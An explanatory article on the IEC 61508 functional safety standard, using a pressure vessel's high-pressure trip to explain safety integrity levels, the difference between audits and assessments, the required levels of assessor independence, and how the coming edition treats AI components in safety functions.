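# Auditor Independence in Functional Safety Standards and in Audits of AI Systems

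## What is functional safety, and who checks it?

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a protective system working correctly when needed. A sensor that cuts the power to an electric motor before its windings overheat provides functional safety. Heat-resistant insulation on the same windings guards against the same hazard, but it does not have to detect or respond to anything, so it is not functional safety. Both examples come from a basic guide by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2004), which publishes international standards for electrical and electronic equipment.

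Many protective systems sit idle nearly all the time, so a plant can run for years with a defective one without anyone noticing until it is needed. Industry therefore relies on people to examine these systems, and the work that went into them, beforehand. IEC 61508, the basic international standard for functional safety, requires some of these examiners to be independent of the people whose work they examine. Some people now argue that audits of AI systems should meet the same requirement.

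### A vessel and its trip

*Functional Safety*, a set of lecture notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (Lundteigen, 2026), works through a case from the process industry. A closed vessel separates a mixture of gas and liquid that would be explosive if it escaped into the air. An ordinary control system keeps conditions in the vessel steady by adjusting valves. Lundteigen assumes that, about once a year, a valve on the outlet closes when it should not. The mixture keeps flowing in, so the pressure rises.

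Two safeguards back up the control system. One is a high-pressure trip, an automatic shutdown in which a transmitter measures the pressure and a programmable controller closes the inlet valve when the reading reaches a limit. The other is a mechanical relief valve that lets gas out to a flare. The plant relies on the relief valve too, but the functional safety standards do not cover it because it has no electronics.

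A hazard analysis determines what the trip must do, and a risk assessment determines how reliably it must do it. With the figures that IEC (2022) gives for a similar vessel in an overview of the standard, the specification would require the trip to close the inlet valve within 2 seconds of the pressure reaching 2.6 bar.

### Safety integrity levels

Engineers express the required reliability as a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. For a function needed about once a year or less, each level corresponds to a range of probabilities that the function will fail when needed.

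| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | In plain terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | fails on fewer than 1 in 10 demands |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | fails on fewer than 1 in 100 demands |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands |

Functions that work more often, or all the time, have bands of their own, which count dangerous failures per hour.

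The vessel needs a SIL 2 trip. Without protection, the pressure would rise dangerously once a year. Suppose the company will tolerate this once in 1,000 years. The safeguards together must then cut the frequency by a factor of 1,000. Lundteigen credits the relief valve with a factor of 10, so the trip must provide the remaining factor of 100 and can fail at most once in 100 demands. This is exactly on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2, so the cautious choice is the stricter SIL 2.

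A trip that fails on 1 demand in 200, somewhat better than the minimum, would let a pressure rise through once in 200 years on average. The relief valve would stop nine out of ten of those, so the vessel would be in danger about once in 2,000 years. This estimate is valid only if the two safeguards fail independently. If one fault can disable both, the vessel would be in danger more often than estimated.

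Some industries do not use SIL 4, because they think it is unrealistic to build and operate a function that reliable. Railway signalling uses it because there are few other safeguards to reduce the risk.

According to Lundteigen, a probability gives an engineer little help in deciding how to write the software, what to document or which tools to trust. Grades guide these decisions because a SIL 3 function has more and stricter requirements on design, procedures and tools than a SIL 1 function. IEC 61508 doesn't list which function needs which grade. The people who analyse the risk decide, and if they get it wrong, everybody after them builds to the wrong target.

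### Random and systematic failure

A trip can fail in two ways, and engineers can calculate the likelihood of only one of them. That one is random hardware failure, which happens at an unpredictable time because a part has degraded. Ladkin (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, explains the term: "It means that your kit breaks." He also quotes the standard's definitions, where the important point is that such failures occur at predictable rates but at unpredictable times.

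These rates can be used to calculate how likely the trip is to fail when it is needed. Suppose that the transmitter, controller and inlet valve together have one dangerous, hidden failure per 100 years of service, and that technicians test the trip once a year. A hidden failure will go unnoticed for half a year on average. The trip is therefore out of action for half a year in every 100, so it has a 1 in 200 chance of failing when a demand comes at a random moment, which is within the SIL 2 range. Better parts or more frequent tests would lower that chance.

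A systematic failure results from a mistake in the specification, the design, the software or a procedure. It happens every time its cause is present, and only a change to the design or the procedure can eliminate it. Replacing a worn part with an identical new one does not help. Software does not wear out, so all of its failures are systematic.

Now suppose that the vessel will burst at 5 bar, and that an engineer copying the limit from the hazard analysis into the specification writes 6.2 bar instead of 2.6. The parts are excellent, and the programmer enters 6.2 as specified. At the annual test, a technician feeds in a signal for 6.2 bar, the valve closes in time, and the trip passes. The calculation still gives 1 failure in 200 demands, because its inputs are the failure rates of the parts and the interval between tests, not the pressure limit. Yet the trip will fail on every real demand.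 A second transmitter would not help, since it would have the same wrong limit.

Testing alone cannot solve this problem. IEC says in its guide that tests are essential, but that in practice it is impossible to determine every way a complex electronic system could fail or to test all its possible behaviour. A test of the trip against its specification also assumes that the specification is right. Somebody has to read the documents, ask where the 6.2 came from, and look at how the people on the project worked.

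Mistakes of this sort are a common cause of the accidents that people have studied. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), traced 34 incidents involving control systems in chemical plants and machinery to the phase of work where the primary cause arose. In the results, which the IEC overview reproduces, specification accounted for 44%, changes after the system had gone into service for 20%, design for 15%, operation and maintenance for 15%, and installation for 6%. So about two-thirds of these systems were defective before anybody switched them on. The sample is small and old. HSE kept the analysis unchanged from a 1995 edition in *Out of control* (2003), judging that the findings still held. The sample also includes only systems that had incidents, so it cannot show how common such defects are in systems that had none. It is still good evidence that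 specification deserves at least as much scrutiny as hardware.

The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019), guidance from a British industry group, goes further and says that at least 90% of failures are preventable to some degree. It cites no data for this figure, which is best read as practitioners' opinion.

The second edition of the standard, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), states in its introduction that the probability of systematic failure cannot in general be quantified. It still allows a company to claim that a safety function meets its target if the company has met all the requirements in the standard, a large part of which concern how people do the work. A claim of SIL 2 for the vessel thus rests partly on a calculation and partly on evidence that people followed a disciplined process,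 which nobody can check by calculation.

### The safety lifecycle and the four checks

IEC 61508 arranges the work in a safety lifecycle of 16 phases. For the vessel, the early phases cover the hazard analysis, the choice of safeguards and the decision that the trip must reach SIL 2. Engineers then write the safety requirements specification, design and build the trip, install it and show that it works. After that the owner operates, tests and maintains it, perhaps for 10 to 30 years, and finally takes it out of service. Anyone who modifies the trip goes back to the phase that the change affects. A decision to run the vessel at a higher pressure, for instance, would reopen the hazard analysis.

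The lifecycle includes four kinds of check, which even practitioners mix up. Verification means checking that each phase produced what it was supposed to, as when an engineer compares the limit in the specification with the limit in the hazard analysis. Validation means demonstrating that the finished trip meets its whole specification, as when a team simulates 2.6 bar on the installed system and times the inlet valve. A functional safety audit is an independent examination of procedures. For example, someone from outside the project might check whether engineers follow the agreed procedure for changing the limit and whether that procedure is any good. A functional safety assessment means judging, from evidence, whether the trip gives the vessel the protection it needs.

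Verification would catch the misplaced 6.2 if the engineer made the comparison with care. Validation would miss it, because the trip meets its specification. An auditor might well discover that nobody had signed off the comparison, but would not judge whether the vessel is safe. An assessor ought to catch the slip, and could also catch a worse error, a hazard analysis that had the wrong limit from the start. According to the 61508 Association, assessment also covers whether the requirements themselves are complete, consistent and sufficient, which validation takes as given.

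Verification and validation are part of normal engineering, and the project's own people can do much of both. Audits are usually part of a company's quality management. For assessments, companies often bring in an outside firm that had no part in the design. In a typical process-industry assessment, as Lundteigen describes it, one or two people prepare for a few days, spend a day or two on site interviewing staff, and read a sample of the main documents. How independent of the project an examiner must be depends on how much harm a failure could cause.

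The assessor's conclusion is a matter of judgement. The 61508 Association calls the verdict on systematic failure "highly subjective" and describes it as a question of whether people made a reasonable effort, given the assessor's experience of good practice. Two competent assessors could disagree about the same vessel, which is one reason it matters who the assessor is and whom they answer to.

### Where IEC 61508 came from, and its standing

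Until the 1980s, engineers built the logic of shutdown systems from electromechanical relays, whose behaviour they could follow on a wiring diagram. When programmable controllers arrived, many engineers doubted that they could be trusted with safety. Software was harder to inspect, its faults could stay hidden for long periods, and people could easily change it and introduce new faults in the process. Bell (2005), in *Introduction to IEC 61508*, describes some 25 years of initiatives worldwide to write guidelines for such systems, and treats IEC 61508 as the major one for industry outside aerospace and the military. Design practice in the 1970s had concentrated on random hardware failure, but the IEC's 2022 overview gives the importance of systematic failure as the reason for having safety integrity levels.

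The IEC published the first edition of the standard in 1998 and the second in 2010, and a draft of part of the next edition was circulating in 2025. A subcommittee on industrial measurement and control prepares the text, and the IEC's national committees vote on it. The first four of the standard's seven parts contain the requirements and definitions, and the other three contain guidance and examples.

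IEC 61508 is deliberately general so that committees in particular industries can build on it. IEC 61511 covers the process industry, IEC 62061 covers machinery, IEC 61513 covers nuclear power, and related standards cover cars and railways. The maker of the vessel's pressure transmitter would work to IEC 61508, while the plant's owner, who buys the transmitter and builds it into a trip, would work to IEC 61511.

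Conformity is not in itself a legal duty. The IEC describes its publications as recommendations for international use. Omron's *Is Application Of IEC 61508 Compulsory Under Any EC Directive?* reprints a 2005 answer from the IEC, which said that no European directive then referred to IEC 61508 and that following the standard created no presumption that a product met the law. A company could still cite it as supporting evidence.

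The standard still matters. HSE's *Functional safety*, a page of guidance for industry, calls it "the general benchmark of good practice". A company whose vessel bursts may have to show that it took reasonable care, and if it ignored the standard, it will need to justify what it did instead.

The IEC does not certify anything either. Independent companies, including the German TÜV firms and Exida, issue what the trade calls SIL certificates. Certification is optional, and Intertek (2026), itself a certification company, warns that no single harmonised scheme governs it. A buyer has to find out how the issuer arrived at a certificate and what it covers. A certificate for the vessel's pressure transmitter, for example, does not show whether someone set the limit at 2.6 bar or 6.2.

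## What does IEC 61508 mean by an audit?

IEC 61508 defines a functional safety audit in clause 3.8.4 of Part 4, which contains the standard's definitions. The audit is a "systematic and independent examination" of whether procedures comply with the plan, are carried out effectively, and are suitable for what they are meant to achieve.

The 2010 text, as the 61508 Association reprints it, seems to contain an editing slip. Read literally, it covers only effective implementation and suitability. The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 and the draft of the first edition, IEC (1997), both treat compliance with the plan as a separate question, so it is safe to assume that the committee meant to include all three.

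### Systematic and independent

IEC does not explain "systematic" in this definition, where the word is unrelated to systematic failure. The fullest account is in *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Under these guidelines, an auditor sets the scope in advance, meaning the sites, departments and activities to audit and the period to cover. The auditor also sets the criteria, which are the requirements to compare the evidence with, such as laws, contracts, industry standards or the company's own procedures. Evidence must be something another person could verify, such as a record or a statement of fact. One aim is that two auditors working separately should reach similar conclusions about the same plant.

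"Independent" is a weaker requirement here than it sounds. ISO counts a company's internal audit of itself as an audit. The 2018 edition of its guidelines says auditors should be independent of the activity they examine "wherever practicable", and acknowledges that small organisations may not manage this fully. According to an explanation of the term published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an auditor can often show independence by having no responsibility for the activity being audited. A colleague from another department could therefore audit the vessel's trip.

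IEC 61508 also leaves auditor independence fairly open. The 1997 draft calls for companies to plan periodic audits and consider how independent the auditors need to be, but its graded tables of independence apply only to those who carry out functional safety assessments.

### Where the wording comes from

The definition is older than IEC 61508. ISO 8402, a quality management vocabulary published in 1986, defined a quality audit in almost the same words, with the same three tests of compliance, implementation and suitability. IEC does not credit ISO for the audit definition, but it almost certainly borrowed it, because the 1997 draft credits ISO 8402 for the definitions of verification and validation a few lines earlier.

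IEC's one substantive change to ISO's definition was to have the auditor examine procedures instead of quality activities "and related results". In functional safety, the assessor judges the results.

The quality tradition also aimed to give people confidence, whereas IEC's definition mentions only the objectives that the procedures are supposed to achieve. ISO's *Quality management and quality assurance* (1994), the revised vocabulary, explains that to "assure" means to give confidence to oneself or to others, and that quality assurance serves customers and authorities as well as the company's own managers. Anyone who argues that safety audits exist to earn outsiders' trust is drawing on the older tradition or adding their own argument.

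ISO has since moved its vocabulary to another standard, ISO 9000, and its current auditing guidelines take their definition of an audit from there. An audit is now a documented process for gathering evidence and judging how far the audit criteria are fulfilled. This replaces the three questions with one, and the answer depends on which criteria are used. If the only criterion is the company's own procedure, an auditor can truthfully report full conformity with a useless procedure. IEC kept the older wording, so its auditor still has to ask whether the procedure itself is adequate.

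### An audit of the valve tests

Suppose the site with the vessel has 20 shutdown valves, including the one on the vessel's inlet. A single procedure requires a technician to close each valve every 12 months and time how long it takes to close. The auditor reads the latest record for each valve and finds that 3 of the 20 tests are overdue. The auditor also notices that the procedure does not require anyone to check whether a closed valve leaks.

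| Question | What the auditor compares | Finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the procedure comply with the plan? | The interval in the procedure and the interval in the safety plan | Both are 12 months, so there is no fault |
| Do people carry it out effectively? | The test records and the 12-month limit | 3 of 20 tests are overdue |
| Is it suitable for its objective? | What the test can reveal and what the valve has to do | The test cannot reveal a leak |

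If the procedure had allowed 24 months while the plan assumed 12, the procedure would not have complied with the plan, even if every technician had kept to the 24 months.

The overdue tests matter because the trip's calculated figure of 1 failure in 200 demands depends on testing it every year. If two years pass between tests, a hidden failure can go unnoticed for twice as long, and the probability of failure doubles to 1 in 100, at the edge of SIL 2.

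The leak is a different problem from the overdue tests. A valve that closes on time but leaks would still let the explosive mixture into the vessel, and the pressure would keep rising, only more slowly. Even if the site did every test on time, all 20 valves could pass and still leak. IEC says in the 1997 draft that periodic tests should aim to catch every dangerous failure, but admits that this is hard to achieve except in simple systems. The site can fix the overdue tests with better scheduling, but to fix the leakage gap it has to rewrite the procedure, and perhaps alter the pipework so that someone can measure a leak with the valve in place.

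Auditors usually look at a sample because they have limited time. If this auditor had drawn only 5 of the 20 records at random, the chance of missing all three overdue tests would have been about 40%. With 10 records it would have been about 10%. ISO's guidelines accept sampling but tie it closely to how much confidence the conclusions deserve. Finding the leakage gap doesn't depend on the sample, because an auditor who knows that valves leak can see it in the procedure.

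John Walkington, a safety manager at the engineering company ABB, writes in Chemical Processing's *Don’t Confuse a Functional Safety Audit with a Functional Safety Assessment* (2017) that the quality staff who do these audits do not primarily need competence in functional safety. He adds that auditors do not assess the adequacy of the work they audit. This is narrower than IEC 61508's definition, which includes suitability. IEC 61511 has a similar gap, because its clause on the purpose of an audit covers only whether the system for managing functional safety is in place, up to date and followed. So in practice, an audit is likely to catch the overdue tests and quite likely to miss the leak, unless the audit team includes someone who understands valves.

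### What an audit cannot conclude

An auditor may conclude that the procedures are sound and that people follow them, or list the gaps and recommend improvements, but the verdict on the vessel's safety belongs to the assessor. According to the 61508 Association, IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 require both an audit and an assessment. (People also call tests of an AI model's behaviour "audits", though such tests do not examine procedures.)

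Following a good procedure does not guarantee a good result. Walkington lists faults that assessors at his company have found at clients' plants and that an audit would almost certainly have missed. In some cases, two safeguards were less independent than the risk assessment assumed, so the safety function was given the wrong target level. On the vessel, this could happen if the trip's transmitter and the relief valve shared one pipe connection that could clog. Engineers could then no longer count on the relief valve for a factor of 10, and the SIL 2 target would be too low, though every form might be complete and signed. In other cases, engineers had used failure rates that were too low, bought devices that did not suit the site conditions, or misjudged how quickly a device had to respond.

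An assessment depends on audits. An assessor who spends a day or two on site can study the design closely but sees very little of the daily routine, and must rely on other people's records to learn whether technicians have kept up with their tests for years. Clause 8.2.7 of Part 1 of the 2010 edition therefore requires the assessor to look at the evidence that audits relevant to the assessment have taken place. The assessment clause of the 1997 draft had no such rule. ABB says the latest edition also strengthened the assessment rules in other ways, such as by requiring a clear boundary for each assessment and a check on suppliers' claims.

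Without audits, the assessor lacks evidence that the procedures work, however good the trip looks on the day of the assessment. If audits have been done and found no problems, the assessor still has to judge the pressure limit, the choice of safeguards and the calculation.

### How an assessment proceeds

IEC set out the audit procedure in a short clause of the 1997 draft, and the 61508 Association describes much the same steps under the current editions.

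An assessment begins with the appointment of one or more assessors. The draft does not specify who appoints them. Under IEC 61511, the plant's owner is responsible for ensuring that assessments take place. According to Walkington, the project team should plan them, but independent people should carry them out, often two, with at least one of them senior. The people being assessed therefore usually help arrange the assessment.

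Under the draft, the assessors have a right of access to everyone involved in any phase of the lifecycle, and to all relevant information and equipment, including software. For the vessel, an assessor could question the engineer who wrote 6.2 bar instead of 2.6, read the hazard analysis and inspect the inlet valve. The assessment also covers the software tools the engineers used, such as compilers, because a faulty tool can introduce faults into a careful design. The clause does not cover what happens if a company refuses access, but an assessor's obvious response would be to withhold a favourable verdict.

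Before the assessment starts, the assessors and the managers responsible for the phases under review must both approve a plan. The plan lists the assessors, their competence and level of independence, the scope, the resources, the expected outputs and any other safety bodies involved. Joint approval prevents later disputes about the assessors' task. It also gives the managers some influence over the scope, although the draft limits this by requiring assessment across all phases of the lifecycle.

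Competence matters more in an assessment than in an audit. The 61508 Association wants formal evidence of it and expects assessors to be skilled in auditing as well as in functional safety, mainly because the most serious failings tend to be in areas that nobody addressed. A checklist helps an assessor examine the work that was done, but noticing that something is missing, such as the leakage test, takes experience.

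The assessors can do the work in stages, subject to one overriding rule: there must be an assessment before the hazard is present. For the vessel, that means before anyone lets the explosive mixture in. IEC 61511 suggests five stages:

1. after the hazard analysis and the safety requirements specification
2. after the design
3. after installation and validation, before start-up
4. after some experience of operation
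5. after a modification, and before the system is taken out of service

Many operators plan only the assessment just before start-up, which the 61508 Association attributes to a misreading of the overriding rule. This does not reduce the amount of assessment work, and the findings come too late to prevent rework. Correcting 6.2 to 2.6 at the first stage means changing a number in a document, but just before start-up it also means changing the program and repeating the tests before the plant can start. Each assessment must also consider the previous one's recommendations and how much has changed since.

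Within a stage, the Association suggests a conventional audit routine. The assessor prepares a checklist and goes through it with the project team at an opening meeting. A contact on the team gathers the evidence, and the assessor examines it clause by clause, raises queries, writes a report and discusses the results at a closing meeting. The Association wants this to be a collaborative effort, and advises an assessor who meets a defensive team to be less critical and more helpful. This is sensible advice about manner but would be bad advice about findings, and an assessor who depends on the team's goodwill may find it hard to soften one without softening the other.

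At the end the assessors recommend acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection. The draft does not define these terms, so the following examples are only illustrations. A trip set at 6.2 bar on a vessel that bursts at 5 bar would deserve rejection. If the limit were right but the test procedure ignored leakage, an assessor might recommend accepting the trip on condition that the company added a leakage test by a certain date. The clause gives the assessors no power to stop the plant, but the company must have procedures for following up their recommendations promptly and resolving them satisfactorily. Under IEC 61511, an assessor must also confirm that earlier recommendations have been resolved before the hazard is present.

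### Who sees the report

The 1997 draft requires a company to document the results of an assessment. Its clauses on documentation, management and assessment do not specify who receives the report or require anyone to publish it. The 61508 Association describes both audits and assessments as feedback for senior management, so the report usually goes to the company that owns the plant or to the supplier whose work the assessors examined.

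Regulators may also see the results of a functional safety assessment. HSE's *Discipline guidance* lists them among its example documents, though it uses the term loosely enough to cover hazard studies. ISO's auditing guidelines tell auditors to protect what they learn and not to use it against the legitimate interests of the organisation they audit. The draft's clauses do not give the people who live next to the vessel a right to read the verdict on it.

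## How independent must the examiner be under IEC 61508?

IEC 61508 leaves the verdict on the vessel's trip to the assessor's judgement but restricts who may be the assessor. The assessor must be sufficiently independent of the project, and the minimum level of independence rises with the SIL of the trip and the harm a failure could cause.

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 sets its rules on assessor independence in clause 8.2.18 of Part 1 and two accompanying tables, according to Intertek's *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026). The Intertek consultant who wrote it had just taught a course where engineers were often unsure what independence meant in practice. Many companies discover that their assessors are not independent enough only late in a project, when the assessors may already work inside the project team and the reporting lines may be hard to change.

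### Three levels of separation

The first edition of the standard defines an independent person, an independent department and an independent organisation in clauses 3.8.10 to 3.8.12 of Part 4. *Programmable Electronic Mining Systems* (Sammarco and Fries, 2003), a US government guide for the mining industry, takes its definitions from that edition but calls the highest level a "third party". Suppose the instrument department at the vessel's site designed the trip.

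| Level | What the assessor must be separate from | Who might qualify |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent person | The tasks and direct responsibilities of the phase under assessment | An engineer in the instrument department who did no work on the trip |
| Independent department | The departments responsible for that phase | An engineer in another department, under another manager |
| Independent organisation | The organisation responsible for that phase, in management and other resources | A safety division with its own director, staff and budget, or an outside firm |

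An independent person only needs to have different tasks. The colleague from the instrument department may sit at the next desk and report to the same manager, who may also be responsible for finishing the trip on time. At the next level, the assessor must have a different manager. An independent organisation must also have its own resources. IEC does not define these, but they presumably include staff and money.

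All three definitions refer to a specific phase of the lifecycle. Read literally, they would let an engineer who mistakenly wrote 6.2 bar instead of 2.6 in the specification serve as the independent person for the design phase, as long as someone else did the design. That engineer is the person least likely to question the figure. If one assessor covered every phase, the engineer would not qualify, because they would be assessing their own specification. A sensible company would avoid the appointment, but the definitions alone do not rule it out.

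The definitions also concern only a person's place in the organisation, so an assessor who meets them at the start can still become part of the project by the end. Nunns, in *The art of assessing functional safety through the supply chain*, writes for ABB that project teams may draw assessors into discussions of detailed fixes, costs and deadlines. He recommends a written code of conduct that allows assessors to give advice only if it cannot compromise their independence. For example, an assessor who designs a leakage test for the inlet valve would have to judge their own test at the next stage.

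### The minimum levels

IEC 61508 sets the minimum level of independence by SIL for designing and building the system. For nearly all other phases, from hazard analysis to decommissioning, the minimum depends on the harm that would follow if the system failed when needed. Each scale has four levels, so one table can show both.

| SIL (design and build) | Typical harm (other phases) | Minimum for a familiar, simple design | Minimum for a novel or complex design |
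| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SIL 1 | Minor injury | Independent person | Independent person |
| SIL 2 | Serious permanent injury, or one death | Independent person | Independent department |
| SIL 3 | Several deaths | Independent department | Independent organisation |
| SIL 4 | Very many deaths | Independent organisation | Independent organisation |

The SIL depends on the harm, how often the function has to act, and what the other safeguards contribute. A SIL 2 function therefore does not always protect against a single death, even though the table puts the two in the same row. Suppose that an explosion of the vessel could kill six people working nearby. The trip needs only SIL 2, partly because the relief valve would stop nine out of ten dangerous pressure rises. But the valve does not make an explosion less deadly, so the harm is still "several deaths".

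If the design is familiar, a colleague from the instrument department could therefore assess the design of the trip, but the hazard analysis would need an assessor from at least a different department. This seems sensible, because a mistake in the hazard analysis would mislead everyone who worked from it.

The 2010 edition applies the SIL scale to components as well as whole functions. The maker of the vessel's pressure transmitter makes only part of the trip, so it claims a "systematic capability" from 1 to 4, which grades how well its methods keep design mistakes out of the product. A transmitter with a claimed systematic capability of 3 needs the same assessor independence as a SIL 3 function.

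IEC changed the notation between editions. The first edition marked a level of independence "HR" for highly recommended, "NR" for positively not recommended, or with a dash for no recommendation either way. A company that chose a lower level than the recommended one was expected to write down its reasons. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments*, a page by a Japanese maker of control and safety systems, quotes the notation of the 2010 edition, in which X marks the minimum required level and Y marks an insufficient one. The levels did not change, but the new wording is harder to mistake for advice.

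### The choice at SIL 2 and SIL 3

SIL 1 and SIL 4 each have one minimum level of independence. SIL 2 and SIL 3 each have two, which the 2010 edition marks X1 and X2, and only one of them applies to a given project. At SIL 2, X1 requires an independent person, who may come from the same department, and X2 requires an independent department.

Yokogawa describes the rule more loosely. According to its page, an independent person can assess a SIL 2 function, but an independent department is preferable. A company that read the rule this way might treat an independent department as optional for a project where it is the minimum. It might also pay for one unnecessarily, which could benefit Yokogawa because it sells assessments.

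Five factors make the stricter level more appropriate:

- the company has no previous experience with a similar design
- the design is more complex
- the design is more novel
- the technology is more novel
- the design has few standardised features

Sammarco and Fries add a higher SIL and a lack of service history to their version of the list. IEC does not explain the choice of factors, but all of them reduce what people can learn from earlier projects. If a company has built the same trip ten times, its engineers have had ten chances to find its faults, and an assessor can compare the new trip with the old ones. A new design has no good example to compare it with, and colleagues in one department are quite likely to share untested assumptions.

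IEC 61508 does not combine the factors into a score, define what counts as complex, or specify whether one factor is enough, so two careful companies could choose different levels of independence for the same trip. Under the standard, a company should record its reasons for the choice unless a standard for its own industry settles the matter.

The people who decide how independent the assessor must be may have an interest in the decision. If the company has already appointed a colleague from the instrument department as assessor, that person helps approve an assessment plan which implies that a colleague is independent enough. The 61508 Association's example checklist for the first assessment includes the question of whether the people assigned to verification, validation and assessment are sufficiently independent. At that stage the company can still change the assessor cheaply, but it is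 the assessor who answers the question.

### Four cases

Suppose the vessel's SIL 2 trip is familiar to the company, which has built several like it with the same make of transmitter and controller and a standard program. None of the five factors applies, so at least an independent person must assess the design. An engineer from the instrument department can do this if he or she had no task or direct responsibility in the design.

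**The same trip in novel technology.** The company now replaces the transmitter with a new type of sensor, which calculates the pressure with software that nobody at the site has used before. The SIL is still 2 because the hazard and the other safeguards are the same. But the technology is novel, the company has no experience with it, and the software probably makes the trip more complex, so the minimum level of independence rises to an independent department. The colleague from the instrument department no longer qualifies.

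The new sensor might break down less often than the old one and improve the calculated figure from 1 failure in 200 demands to 1 in 500. This would not lower the minimum independence required of the examiner, because the calculation covers only random hardware failure, and the concern with a new sensor is a mistake in its design or software.

Suppose that the company tolerates a dangerous pressure rise only once in 10,000 years instead of once in 1,000. The trip must then make such a rise 1,000 times less frequent instead of 100, so the cautious choice is SIL 3. With the familiar transmitter, the assessor must come from at least an independent department. With the new sensor, the assessor must come from an independent organisation, which is two levels above the first case, one for the stricter target and one for the novelty.

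When a system performs several safety functions, the one with the highest SIL determines the minimum independence of the assessor for the whole system. Suppose the controller that runs the SIL 3 trip also stops a pump when the vessel runs low on liquid, a function that needs only SIL 1. The assessor must be independent enough for SIL 3 even when examining the pump function, which on its own would need only an independent person to assess it.

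The rule makes sense because the pump and trip functions share a controller, so a mistake in the pump program could stop the trip from working. If the company moved the pump function to a separate system, a colleague could assess that function. This gives the company a reason to keep minor functions out of its most critical systems.

These cases follow IEC 61508 itself. The vessel's owner would normally work to IEC 61511, which is more relaxed about independence.

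### An independent organisation can be in-house

An independent organisation can be part of the same company. Omron's *Is There Any Correlation Between The Level Of Independence Required* reprints a 2005 answer from the IEC on whether the required level of independence means that a company needs third-party certification. The IEC answered that this depends on the company's organisation and expertise. A company may use an internal organisation where the tables call for an independent one, provided that it is skilled in risk assessment and safety-related systems and has management and other resources separate from those of the main development work.

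Under the same guidance, some companies may have to hire outsiders even for the lower levels. A firm whose six engineers all worked on the trip has no independent person left, so it needs an outsider at SIL 1. A large chemical company with a central safety division might assess a SIL 4 function with its own staff. The required level therefore does not show whether anyone from outside the company took part.

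The required separation between internal divisions is open to interpretation, because all divisions of a company eventually report to the same chief executive and the definition does not specify the level at which their reporting lines may meet. A practical test would be whether anyone responsible for delivering the project can affect the assessor's pay, promotion or budget. A safety division that reports to the director of engineering would fail this test if that director is also responsible for delivering the project.

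The term "third party" adds to the confusion because sources use it differently. Sammarco and Fries explicitly include a division or subsidiary of the same company. Lundteigen uses it for an external company that had no part in the design, which is closer to ordinary usage. The term alone therefore doesn't show whether the assessor worked for the company that built the system.

Intertek says that at higher safety integrity levels (SILs) the standard increasingly calls for assessment that is independent of the development organisation. An in-house assessor could still meet this expectation, although Intertek offers to fill the role itself at SIL 3 and above. Intertek also says the added independence protects against people's tendency to confirm their own beliefs, but this is its own interpretation and does not appear in the rules on minimum levels of independence.

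### Who pays the assessor

The definitions require separate management and resources but do not cover who pays for the assessment. An outside firm counts as an independent organisation even though the plant's owner selects it, agrees the scope with it, pays its fee and decides whether to hire it again.

Under this definition, funding could matter more for an internal division than for an outside firm. If the project's managers controlled the division's budget, it would be hard to argue that its resources were separate. An outside firm may depend on a single client for much of its income and still meet the definition, because it has its own managers, staff and accounts. So the definition might disqualify an internal assessor over its budget while accepting an external one that is just as financially dependent.

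Some companies that sell safety systems, including Yokogawa and ABB, also sell assessments. Yokogawa offers independent assessments of any make of system, which would include its own. Assessing its own systems could still satisfy the definition if its assessors were separate enough from its designers, but a buyer would have to ask how that separation works. Nunns lists the demands of certification bodies and the supply of competent staff among the influences on whether a company assesses its own work.

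### Independence of auditors in the 2010 edition

The first edition of IEC 61508 has a table that sets levels of independence according to possible harm, and it applies to "those carrying out functional safety assessment". The 2010 edition kept both of the standard's independence tables in its clause on assessment. Neither table sets a level for auditors.

A company with a SIL 3 trip could therefore have someone from the instrument department audit the valve tests, as long as that person did not carry them out. The assessor of the trip's design would have to come from another department or an independent organisation. But the assessor relies on audits for much of the evidence about daily routine, so a strict rule for the assessor is less useful if the auditor is less independent.

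Two practices can reduce this problem. Assessors usually apply audit techniques themselves, according to the 61508 Association, so they can read a sample of the original test records instead of relying on the auditor's summary. A note to the definition also allows a company to carry out an audit as part of an assessment. It would then be natural to hold the auditor to the assessor's level of independence, though the note does not include this requirement.

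### The third edition

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 remains current, but IEC is about to replace it. IEC circulated a draft of Part 1 to its national committees in February 2025, and the final votes on Parts 1 and 2 closed on 13 November 2026. IEC had labelled the new text as a 2026 edition, but its status after the vote was still "in development". The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date, and *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), an overview by the technology consultancy Gofore, gives 2027 for the main parts.

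Many of the changes have little to do with independence. According to Gofore, they include clearer rules on fault detection, data communication and engineers' software tools. IEC's list of changes to Part 1 includes more detailed competence requirements, which will affect assessors as well as designers.

The new edition also clarifies how the standard applies to artificial intelligence inside a safety function. Lundteigen says that the 2010 edition does not permit AI, and that it expects software to have properties that are difficult to achieve with AI. For example, a trained system's specification is partly implicit in its training data, and nobody can review its code in the usual way.

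IEC's 2025 draft sorts such software into technology classes taken from joint work with ISO. Broadly, engineers can develop and review class I software under existing safety standards. Class II software needs additional methods, and nobody has yet identified sufficient methods for class III. The draft applies to class I software, and to class II software when combined with the extra requirements of a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. It does not apply to class III software, although the hardware that runs it can still have a SIL.

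The new edition might therefore allow the new sensor in the second case to use a trained neural network, which the 2010 edition would not. The network would still be a novel technology, which is one reason for a more independent assessor. Anton Alexeev, who wrote Gofore's overview, doubts that the field is ready. He expects it to mature at about the same time as a reliable app for telling edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. The changes concern AI as a component of a protective system and do not cover audits of AI companies or general-purpose AI models.

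The most important change for auditors is a new Annex B on levels of independence. The annex is normative, so a company must follow it to conform to the standard. In the draft, it contains three tables of minimum levels, one for verification, one for validation, and one for audit and assessment together. IEC lists these requirements among the significant changes from the 2010 edition. Audits also get their own clause, separate from the clause on assessment.

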